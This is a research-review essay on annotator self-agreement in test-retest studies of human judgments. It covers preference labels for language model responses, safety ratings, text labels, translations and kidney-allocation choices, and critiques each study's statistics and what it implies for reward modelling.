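Evidence from choices between gambles suggests that real people change between sessions. Birnbaum reports that he and a colleague found individuals who reversed their choices on all 20 problems from one block to another. If each reversal were an independent coin toss, that would happen about once in a million comparisons. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, report that people reverse fewer choices between blocks close together in time, and propose a model in which the weights people give to prizes and probabilities drift gradually. Memory could explain why people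 reverse fewer choices when blocks are closer together, but not why someone would reverse all 20.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that Birnbaum's statistical tests had unknown false-positive rates and gave results that did not replicate within the same participant. Birnbaum disputes both points. The argument is about whether successive choices are independent in particular experiments with gambles, and it does not affect the logic of repeating items within and between sessions. It also does not settle whether preferences about language model responses drift in the same way.

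Birnbaum counts misreading the problem, forgetting part of it and weighing it up wrongly as errors, as well as pressing the wrong key, and he lets e differ from one problem to another. A nearly indifferent annotator would also flip within a session and so have a high e. Smith and Stephenson similarly counted it as an error when an undecided survey respondent tossed a "mental coin" and said "agree", because the correct answer was "undecided". An annotator who must pick one of two equally good responses can't answer "undecided", and it makes little sense to call either choice wrong. Pairs in which one response is obviously better are still needed to find out how much of e comes from lapses.

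With even splits and errors that are equally likely in both directions, we can use the two flip rates to estimate how often preferences changed. Suppose annotators flip on 18 percent of pairs seen twice in one session and on 30 percent of pairs seen a month apart. If c is the share of pairs on which their preference has changed, then 0.30 = 0.18 + c(1 − 2 × 0.18), and c is about 19 percent. Memory would make this estimate too high, because it suppresses flips far more within a session than a month later, so some random variation would be counted as changed preferences. This is a particular risk for preference labels because long and distinctive responses may be easier to recognise than gambles.

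## Planned re-tests of people judging text

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to directly measuring how often people reverse preference labels. In its re-test, ten people judged 75 pairs of language model responses twice and preferred the same response both times on 68 percent of pairs. Larger planned re-tests have covered other judgments about text, such as whether a post is offensive. They help show whether a figure near 68 percent is plausible and how much of the remaining 32 percent could be due to carelessness.

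### Ten people, three days later

The researchers wanted to know whether people like an assistant to use personal information about them. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant built a profile from their own ChatGPT history, supplied recent queries and described events from the past month. For each query, one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two responses, one with access to nine entries from that person's profile and events and one without. A language model then screened the pairs, and the researchers kept the 15 per person in which the personal information made the most difference. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

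One participant had asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next afternoon. Both responses recommended two blocks of work. The response with personal information put the first block at noon, when the participant was usually most productive, and gave clock times. The other left the times open but added a technical check for the next morning. The participant called the response without personal information much better, but the same person could plausibly weigh these advantages differently on another day.

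Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First label | Same response preferred again | Rate | Approximate 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 78% |

These intervals were calculated as if the 75 repeats were independent, but each participant contributed seven or eight on average, and some people are probably more consistent than others. A correlation of just 0.1 among each person's results would widen the overall interval to roughly 54 to 81 percent. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but its interval is −7 to 37 points, so it could be due to chance. Measuring self-agreement to within three points would take about 930 independent repeats.

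The 32 percent of pairs without a match is an upper limit on the flip rate. Participants had initially preferred one response in all 75 pairs, and the researchers counted a match only if the participant preferred that response again, so a later "about the same" was a mismatch. They don't report how many of the 24 mismatches were ties. In the main study, participants called 18 percent of pairs about the same. The same share of the 75 re-tested pairs would be 14 ties, leaving 10 flips, a flip rate of 13 percent. That probably overstates the number of ties, because participants had already expressed a preference on these pairs. The true rate probably lies between 13 and 32 percent, before accounting for sampling error.

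The repeated pairs also weren't typical of the dataset. A random draw of 75 would have included about 14 that the participant had first called a tie, but the re-test had none, so the researchers seem to have left out ties. Strong preferences made up 61 percent of the repeats, compared with 43 percent of all preferences in the main study (291 of 673). Weighting the two rates in the table by the main study's proportions lowers self-agreement from 68 to about 65 percent. Including ties would probably lower it further, because people are likely to be close to indifferent on those pairs.

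Two features of the design could have raised self-agreement instead. After three days, people may still remember an answer about their own plans or hobbies. The researchers also don't report whether they swapped the positions of the two responses, so a participant who habitually chose the left-hand response could have looked consistent.

### No matching figure for agreement between people

Every participant judged responses to their own queries, so no two people saw the same pair. Strangers could have judged the pairs, but they would not have known whether noon was a good time for that participant to work. Without a rate of agreement between people on the same pairs, we can't compare it with how often people agree with themselves to separate inconsistency from lasting differences in taste.

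The 68 percent is in the middle of the 60 to 75 percent usually reported for different annotators, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree with themselves about as often as they disagree with each other. Many of the published figures come from studies that excluded ties or didn't allow them, whereas a tie in this re-test lowered self-agreement. If 14 of the mismatches were ties, excluding them would raise self-agreement to 84 percent, well above the usual range. Unlike most annotators, the participants also judged answers to their own questions, so they may have had firmer views.

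Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers discarded them and trained and tested a reward model on the 291 pairs in which participants had rated one text "much better." The model predicted 72.8 percent of choices by people whose judgments it had not been trained on, which the researchers describe as approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9 percent.

Self-agreement is the minimum accuracy of the best possible predictor, not the maximum, so that comparison does not show that the model had almost reached the limit of what can be predicted. Suppose that choice probabilities stay the same between sessions and that a perfect predictor always names the response the participant would choose more often. If participants have fixed preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the others, the predictor will be right 74 percent of the time, which equals their self-agreement.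 If they are equally inconsistent on every pair, it will be right 85 percent of the time, because participants who choose their preferred response 85 percent of the time agree with themselves 74 percent of the time. The model may therefore have had up to 12 points left to gain, even ignoring the wide interval around 73.9 percent.

Participants failed to repeat 12 of their 46 strong preferences. Near-indifference doesn't easily explain this if they meant "much better" literally. Some of the 12 may have changed only to a tie. In other cases, participants may have used "much better" loosely or answered carelessly in one of the sessions. The researchers removed 151 of the 972 first-session judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, so there was some carelessness in the data. They don't report whether they applied the same checks to the repeats.

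### Choosing by agreed rules

Self-agreement was much higher, at 90.5 percent, when researchers compared texts by rules they had drawn up in advance. Berijanian, Dork and colleagues (2024) studied ways of turning a passage into a list of causes and effects in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence*. For example, a sentence about blue mussels settling on wind turbines becomes a link from "turbine structures" to "blue mussels", marked as an increase. Seven of the researchers compared pairs of these lists, some written by people and some by language models, and chose the better one or called a tie. They followed eight ranked guidelines, such as preferring wording close to the original text, and if two conflicted, the higher-ranked one took priority.

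The judges had ranked guidelines, so they had less to weigh each time than the participants in the memory study did. They also knew the material well because they had written their own lists for the same passages, though they never judged their own work. Both advantages should raise self-agreement above what paid annotators would achieve on open-ended responses.

Berijanian and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they repeated, how long they waited, or whether they swapped the order. If 90.5 percent is a simple share of repeats, there were at least 21 repeats, the smallest number that can produce that percentage (19 out of 21). With only 21 repeats, the 95 percent interval would run from 71 to 97 percent.

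Their results do allow a rough comparison with agreement between people. All seven judges gave the same answer on half of a shared set of comparisons, six did so on another 20 percent, five on 20 percent and four on the last 10 percent. Two judges drawn at random would therefore disagree on 21 to 23 percent, depending on how the minority split between the other answers. Judges disagreed with themselves on 9.5 percent of repeats. If the repeats came from similar comparisons, lasting differences between judges would account for more than half of their disagreement with each other, even after they had agreed on the rules. That share is very approximate because the number of repeats is uncertain.

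### Repeats within one session

A re-test within a single session leaves little time for preferences to change. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested annotators this way in a study of how similar people find two responses to the same prompt. Eight annotators rated overall similarity from 1 to 5, then returned a day later to rate similarity of meaning and of form separately. In each session, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between, which took about nine minutes or more at their pace.

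Annotators gave the same rating on 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 19 of 24 for meaning and 18 of 24 for form. No rating changed by more than one point. These ratings measure similarity rather than preference, and a one-point change on this scale is closer to a change from "slightly better" to "much better" than to a reversal. The exact-match rates of 67 to 79 percent therefore don't show how often annotators reverse a preference.

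Each annotator was within one point of their own earlier rating every time, whereas different annotators were within one point of each other on 78 percent of comparisons for overall similarity, 82 percent for meaning and 84 percent for form. With only 24 repeats, the true rate of self-agreement could still be as low as 86 percent, so the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is clearer for overall similarity than for form.

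Qiu and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle ordered ratings and annotators who saw different items. Alpha was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning, although annotators repeated their own ratings about equally well on both. Annotators therefore seem to have had fairly stable but differing ideas of what it means for two texts to say the same thing. Layout is easier to compare, because anyone can see whether both texts have bullet points.

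The study included pairs of identical responses, which make it possible to estimate how much carelessness contributed. Annotators gave these pairs the maximum score 46 of 48 times and a 4 the other two times. A random click would land on the maximum one time in five, so annotators can't have clicked at random on more than about 5 percent of these items. Lapses at that rate would change at most about 8 percent of repeated ratings, far fewer than the 21 to 33 percent that did change. Most of the changes probably came from annotators whose impression fell between two points on the scale. However, identical texts are easy to spot, and an annotator who notices them may still skim two long responses that differ.

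### Safety ratings four months apart

Over longer periods, some people change a very large number of answers. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had raters judge the last reply in each of 990 chatbot conversations. Raters answered "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" to 24 questions about each reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and political references, plus one question about whether the conversation made sense. The researchers repeated the exercise four months later with another group of 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part the first time.

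Eleven of the 19 contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues don't report how many answers each of them repeated, so we can't convert these counts into rates of self-agreement. Nobody could repeat more than 990 × 25, or 24,750, answers, so the rater with 3,199 contradictions changed at least 13 percent of their repeated answers. Raters judged an average of about 412 conversations in each phase. If this rater judged that many, and the same ones both times, they changed 31 percent.

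Even 13 percent is high for this task, because raters mostly agreed with each other. On average, two raters gave different answers to about 7 percent of the questions, based on the study's measure of the distance between their lists of answers. The least consistent rater changed their own answers almost twice as often as that. This is compatible with the ceiling on flip rates, which applies to the average over a pool and not to each rater, and some groups disagreed much more than others. Among men in India from one of the two recruitment sources, two raters gave different answers about 18 percent of the time.

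Thousands of changed answers may come from far fewer changes of mind. A rater who decided to use "unsure" more often, or who read "political references" more broadly the second time, would change their answer to the same question on hundreds of conversations. Aroyo and colleagues suggest that extraneous factors influence raters from one sitting to the next, but the counts alone don't show whether answers changed because of such factors or because the rater understood the questions differently. Similarly, an annotator who changes their mind about one general rule, such as whether long answers are better, could reverse their labels on many preference pairs.

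### Two weeks and 3,200 repeated labels

Researchers who work with text rarely check whether annotators give the same label when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this self-agreement, or less than 0.07 percent. Many of the other papers had no annotators, so the share among studies that collected labels must be higher. Still, the number is very small for a field that routinely reports agreement between annotators. The reason given for repeating labels, if any, was usually quality control. None of the 56 papers discussed whether a changed answer might be valid or informative in itself.

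Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own re-test with 200 items, 50 from each of four tasks, choosing items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Annotators decided whether posts were offensive; whether texts were positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether a phrase referred to something. The last task, anaphora resolution, helps in working out what a word like "it" stands for. Of the 30 crowdworkers who began, 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart, which gave 3,200 repeated labels.

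| Task | Self-agreement | Between-annotator agreement | Changed labels as a share of disagreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| All | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

Under the simple model of choice, the last column shows the share of disagreement that comes from annotators' own inconsistency, about three quarters overall. On these items, a second judgment from the same person would have differed from the first almost as often as a judgment from someone else.

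The overall figure has a margin of error of two or three points, but it doesn't necessarily apply to preference labels. Items that had already divided annotators are probably harder than average, and harder items lower both kinds of agreement. If most of them were ambiguous, they would also make inconsistency look more important than lasting differences. However, Abercrombie's group found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5 percent, in an earlier re-test of hate speech labels that used the same recruitment site and a similar interval.

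A few careless people could not have produced this result, because self-agreement varied little among the 16 annotators. It ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points with 200 items each. The annotators could all have been similarly careless, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that inattention may explain some of the changes. But if annotators had fixed opinions about what is offensive and changed labels only because of lapses, they would have had to answer at random on 30 percent of items to reach the measured rate. That is unlikely, since all of them had a perfect approval record on the site.

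The gap between self-agreement and between-annotator agreement was largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which sounds like the most objective of the tasks. Annotators agreed with themselves 14 points more often than with each other on this task, compared with about 6 points for offensive language and sentiment. They may have had different but stable standards for how certain a conclusion must be before it "follows". Abercrombie and colleagues had expected lasting differences between annotators to matter more for social judgments than for linguistic ones, but the results did not support this.

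They had also hoped to use the two agreement rates to work out why annotators disagreed about an item. If annotators agreed with themselves but not with each other, the item should be subjective, and if they did neither, it should be ambiguous or difficult. Two language researchers tested this by reading the items and classifying each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two researchers agreed poorly with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their classifications did not explain the agreement rates. This adds to the doubts about *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang and colleagues also explained disagreement by reading the texts.

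### Judgments of translations

Machine translation is the only area of language research where researchers report self-agreement with any regularity, and it accounts for more than half of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found. Most of the translation papers measure how consistently people evaluate translations. In one common method, which closely resembles preference labelling, an annotator sees two or more translations of the same text and says which is best.

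People agree with each other less about translations than about language model responses. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) reports that kappa between annotators is typically around 0.3 when they rank translations, citing the 2016 results of WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. In the paper's own experiment, professional translators compared human and machine translations of Chinese news articles, with ties allowed. Pairs of translators gave the same answer 45 to 55 percent of the time, with kappa between 0.13 and 0.32.

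With the level of chance agreement in that experiment, a kappa of 0.3 corresponds to the same answer on about 54 to 59 percent of comparisons. Given the ceiling on flip rates, self-agreement could be anywhere from that level to 100 percent.

Annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with one another, for example because they use ties differently. One translator never called a pair of documents a tie, while another did so for 15 of 50 pairs. If both kept to these habits, they would disagree on those 15 pairs every time they repeated the task. Läubli and colleagues also gave no guidance on how serious different errors were, so the translators could have consistently judged errors by different standards.

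Carelessness explains little of the disagreement in that experiment either. In some pairs, the researchers scrambled the words of one translation to make the right answer obvious. The translators preferred the intact version in 162 of 168 cases and called the other six ties, yet they agreed on only about half of the real comparisons. The main remaining explanations are that translators were nearly indifferent between the two versions and that they applied different standards. Separating these would require each translator to judge the same pairs again.

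### The effect of the interval

The re-tests differ so much in what people judged that comparing them can't show how self-agreement changes with time.

| Source | What people judged | Interval | Sides swapped | Repeats | Same answer both times | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | better of two responses to their own query | 3 days | not reported | 75 | 68.0% | no shared pairs |
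| Berijanian and colleagues | better of two lists of causes and effects, or a tie | not reported | not reported | not reported | 90.5% | about 77% to 79% |
| Qiu and colleagues | similarity of two responses: overall / meaning / form | same session | yes | 24 for each | 67% / 79% / 75% | within one point: 78% / 82% / 84% |
| Aroyo and colleagues | safety of a chatbot's reply | 4 months | single replies | not reported | no rate available | about 93% |
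| Abercrombie and colleagues | four kinds of text label | 2 weeks | single items | 3,200 | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The interval between an item's first and repeat labels is often unknown, even in work that measures self-agreement. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not give enough information to work it out, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session. A few used much longer intervals, up to a year.

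Two of the reviewed papers compared several intervals for the same task, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) repeated ratings after a few minutes to a few days, so fading memory of the first answer could easily explain the decline. Li and colleagues (2010) used intervals of one week, two weeks and one month, and self-agreement kept falling. Fading memory is less likely to explain the later part of that decline.

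The annotators were linking words in a sentence to the matching words in its translation, so taste is unlikely to be the explanation either. They may have drifted away from the conventions they first followed for awkward cases, such as a word with no direct equivalent. Annotators who compare language model responses under detailed instructions could drift in the same way. A three-day re-test like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would miss most of that drift, so self-agreement after a month could well be lower than 68 percent.

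## Repeated items found in existing rating datasets

People sometimes rate the same response twice without a planned re-test. For example, someone who types "Hello" to a chatbot in two conversations may get the same greeting both times and rate it twice. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for such repeats. They argue that many annotations may not record real preferences, and that researchers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine labels from people who disagree.

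Some annotators gave very different scores to identical text. How often this happens is much less clear, because most of the pairs counted as inconsistent were not exact repeats.

### The two datasets and the search

The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses to their own messages. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked them to hold six conversations each. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two responses to each later message, and the participant rated both. The task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average.

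In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts, rather than responses, were on a scale from 0 to 100.

To find repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and falls as their meanings diverge. In PRISM, they looked for pairs of prompts by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.90. Nobody in *PluriHarms* rated the same prompt twice, so they lowered the threshold to 0.70 for that dataset, which gave seven pairs of prompts, with ratings from 100 annotators. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in *PluriHarms* (35.7 percent).

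### The median annotator in PRISM

Alongside the overall rate of 19.9 percent, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their own pairs. But an earlier version of the paper reported that only 103 annotators, about 27 percent of those with any pairs, had at least one inconsistent pair, so the median annotator's rate among the 683 pairs was zero. The 56.4 percent therefore can't be explained by a few consistent annotators supplying most of the pairs, which can pull an overall rate below the median.

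The 56.4 percent seems to come from a much larger pool. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9 percent of them were inconsistent. Nearly all of these pairs are probably different responses to a single message. Four answers to an opening message make six such pairs, and each later turn adds one more, so the dataset could contain up to about 67,000. Participants wrote only about 27,000 messages, so they would have had to repeat themselves constantly to produce 43,933 pairs any other way.

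If so, 56.4 percent is how often a typical participant scored one response at least 15 points above another, a difference the slider was meant to record. The appendix also suggests this reading, since 51 percent of pairs of prompts with a similarity between 0.60 and 0.70 were inconsistent, compared with 55 percent of pairs of identical prompts. If people were contradicting themselves, their scores should differ more when the prompts differ. This reading would also mean that about 45 percent of the response pairs for identical prompts were less than 15 points apart, and people could easily reverse a preference that close.

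The smaller pool has a similar problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, participants had given different scores to different responses, possibly because one was better. Ghafouri and colleagues then dropped 21 of the 65 because two models had written the same text, which left 44.

### Prompts that should get different scores

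Many of the inconsistencies in *PluriHarms* are also to be expected. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs of prompts to be equivalent and the other four to differ in harm. For example, they thought that annotators should rate a prompt asking how to win the trust of children under 12 online as more harmful than one asking about 14- to 16-year-olds, because younger children are more vulnerable.

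The count of 240 nevertheless includes every gap of 15 points or more, whatever its direction. The appendix's rules and percentages imply that in about 106 of the 240, annotators had given the higher score to the prompt that the researchers themselves considered more harmful. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its version would require more than 240 gaps above 15 points.)

The same study has a more informative, narrower count, in which ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons on the equivalent pairs. On the other pairs, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt at least 16 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons. Together these are 11.6 percent of all comparisons. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

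These counts depend on a single researcher's judgment of which prompts are equivalent. In one pair judged equivalent, the first prompt asks which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs commonly hold, and the second asks where its chief executive went to college. Someone who cares about privacy could reasonably object more to the question about an individual. In another pair, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in software, but only one adds "without exploiting them". Ghafouri and colleagues counted similar safety wording as a real difference in a pair about self-injury.

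They also ran a small survey with minimal wording changes, in which about 13 percent of annotators gave inconsistent scores. This result and the narrower count suggest that wording affects some people's scores a lot, but neither shows how often people would change their answers if the wording stayed the same.

### Forty-four identical responses

The 44 remaining PRISM pairs come closest to a re-test. In each, one participant gave the same model's identical response to the same message two scores that were between 15 and 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs into four categories. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no opinion on the question. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. A *measurement artifact* results from a failure of the rating process, such as confusion about the task. The fourth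 category is genuine preferences that have not yet settled.

| Category | Pairs | Mean gap | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | a friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | a noncommittal answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | a reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
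| Genuine, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't measure how often people are inconsistent, because every pair was chosen for having a gap of at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from estimating base rates. If all identical repeats were among the 683 pairs, their number could be anywhere from 44 to 591, and the rate of large score changes could be anywhere from 7 to 100 percent.

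A changed score is also different from a flipped preference. Someone who scores a response 87 and later 54 still prefers it if they score the alternative 40 both times. But if two responses start at 62 and 60, a 5-point drop in the first reverses the preference when the second stays the same, and Ghafouri and colleagues' rule would count that change in score as consistent.

Participants also scored each response alongside others. A plain greeting may look good beside three clumsy ones and poor beside three warm ones, so someone with steady tastes could score it differently each time. A re-test of preference labels largely avoids this problem because the annotator sees the same two responses both times. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a ranking and adds some noise to each person's scores.

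Participants may have seen some of the 44 pairs side by side rather than at different times. After the opening turn, they were shown two responses from the same model together, and short replies could be identical. Several examples are messages that make sense only in the middle of a conversation, such as "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." A participant is unlikely to have typed this in two conversations, got the same one of 21 models and received the same reply. They more likely saw both copies together and scored one 63 and the other 85. If so, the difference is unlikely to reflect a change of mind over time. The participant may not have noticed that the replies were identical, or may have felt obliged to favour one.

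The greeting must be a real repeat, because no single turn showed three responses from the same model. But its three scores form three pairs, so it probably accounts for 3 of the 25 non-attitudes. Without those pairs, the mean gap for non-attitudes would fall to about 33 points, the same as for constructed preferences.

### Whether the categories identify a cause

Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories by reading the exchanges, much as Zhang and colleagues did to explain disagreement between annotators. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange. Generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, typically counted as non-attitudes because the researchers could think of no reason to prefer one score over another.

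Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 generic exchanges and 7 of the 8 factual ones as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based ones. They present this strong association between content type and category as evidence that their categories are meaningful. However, they used content type to choose the category, so they would have found a strong association whatever caused the scores to change.

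The researchers' own framework doesn't support the distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences in this dataset either. They identify non-attitudes by changed answers to the same item and constructed preferences by sensitivity to wording. All 44 pairs show changed answers to the same item with no change of wording, so the researchers could use only the content to tell the categories apart. They admit that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

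The rules also make carelessness hard to detect. The researchers recognised measurement artifacts by careless scores on obviously bad responses, such as one that merely repeats the user's message. An equally careless score for a good greeting would count as a non-attitude, so the 9 percent is better read as a lower limit on careless scoring among these pairs.

Some of the scores look careless. Four of the nine examples Ghafouri and colleagues give from PRISM include a score of exactly 50, which is hard to hit on purpose on a slider without visible numbers. If the slider started in the middle, these participants may never have moved it.

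### Consistency and ratings of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases judgments of safety. In *PluriHarms*, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between inconsistency and an annotator's average harm rating was −0.65.

This measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated items. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

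inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But prompts in the same theme can differ greatly in severity, and an annotator who notices this will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

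The scale's maximum of 100 makes this worse when comparing strict and lenient annotators. Suppose a lenient annotator scores five prompts in one theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict annotator sees the same differences but scores every prompt 40 points higher, up to the maximum. The theme then gets one 90 and four 100s. The lenient annotator's ratio is about 0.27 and the strict annotator's about 0.04, although neither has contradicted themselves. Dividing by each person's variance doesn't fix this, because the maximum compresses scores for harmful prompts more than scores for mild ones. Some of the negative correlation could therefore come from the scale.

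To see whether this affects decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority for 18.6 percent of prompts. But the appendix lists 17 prompts that changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 that changed when only the less consistent half did. The total of 28 would be 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts. If the reported figure combines both counts, removing the less consistent half changed the majority for only about 11 percent of prompts.

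Both figures need to be compared with results from randomly chosen halves of the annotators, since any change of voters will change the classification of some prompts with scores close to 50. Removing lenient annotators will also make more prompts count as harmful, even if those annotators are reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Replies to other explanations

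The simplest alternative explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and perform consistently on clear-cut items, and that inconsistencies depend on wording and content, which random clicking would not explain. Passing the checks rules out annotators who ignore the task throughout, but someone can pass every check and still leave one slider untouched. The link with content is weak evidence in PRISM because the researchers used content to classify the cases. The differences between supposedly equivalent harm prompts are better evidence, though they could also include careless scores.

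Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether traits such as age, education, politics and social media use could identify inconsistent annotators. These traits explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and they found no separate cluster of bad annotators. This suggests that the inconsistency doesn't come from a few identifiable people, but the ratio measures spread within themes, so it provides little evidence about lapses.

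Another objection is that a better statistical model could account for the noise, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference may contain some if the wording stays fixed. This distinction would matter in practice if researchers could tell the two apart, but the 44 pairs don't show that they can. Ghafouri and colleagues' other argument, that inconsistent annotators are biased towards leniency, relies on the inconsistency ratio.

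They also argue that not all errors will average out in large datasets. Averaging removes random errors, but if most annotators react to the same irrelevant phrase, more labels will only make the result look more certain. The argument is sound, even if their data do not establish how large the problem is.

They respond to the objection that checking consistency costs too much by arguing that a small number of planned repeats would help. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This many repeats is enough to detect someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators. With 20 repeats and a true self-agreement of 75 percent, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way.

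Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators who agree with themselves only about half the time on two-way choices are probably producing non-attitudes. This test, like the duplicate checks Liu and colleagues proposed, would need some pairs with an obvious answer to avoid penalising careful annotators.

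## Moral choices repeated over two weeks

In two recent studies, people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. As in preference labelling, participants compared two options and picked one. Both research groups wanted to know whether AI systems can learn people's values from such choices. Participants saw some pairs up to 20 times within about two weeks. These repeats let researchers measure each person's consistency, whereas a single re-test gives only a rough average for the group.

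Kidney allocation is also a realistic use for this kind of data. Researchers have proposed AI tools that would help allocate scarce medical resources according to the priorities of doctors, patients or the public. They infer those priorities from pairwise choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) points out that the standard methods for doing this assume people's preferences are stable. Most surveys of this kind ask each question only once.

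A patient's profile lists only a few facts, so participants are less likely to overlook something than annotators who read several paragraphs of a language model's response. This should make self-agreement higher than it is for preference labels. But the profiles also look much alike, which makes a repeated pair harder to recognise and should lower self-agreement.

### Up to ten sessions per person

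*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, which recruited 30 and 82 people. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers designed three of these pairs so that nearly everyone would agree and three so that people would disagree. To make repeats harder to notice, they randomized which side each patient appeared on and the order of the features. A habit of choosing the left-hand patient would therefore cause flips instead of hiding them.

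Boerstler and colleagues analysed only the 19 and 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions and dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check, so the results come from the more committed participants.

In the second study, average response stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on the uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on the controversial ones. In one controversial pair, participants chose Patient A over Patient B 52.9 percent of the time. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese.

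Participants varied widely in how consistently they answered such pairs. On the evenly divided pair, about 27 percent gave the same answer every time, while about 7 percent had a stability below 60 percent, which is close to chance. These shares come from a breakdown whose counts add up to 55 people, three more than the study analysed. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

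### Converting response stability to self-agreement

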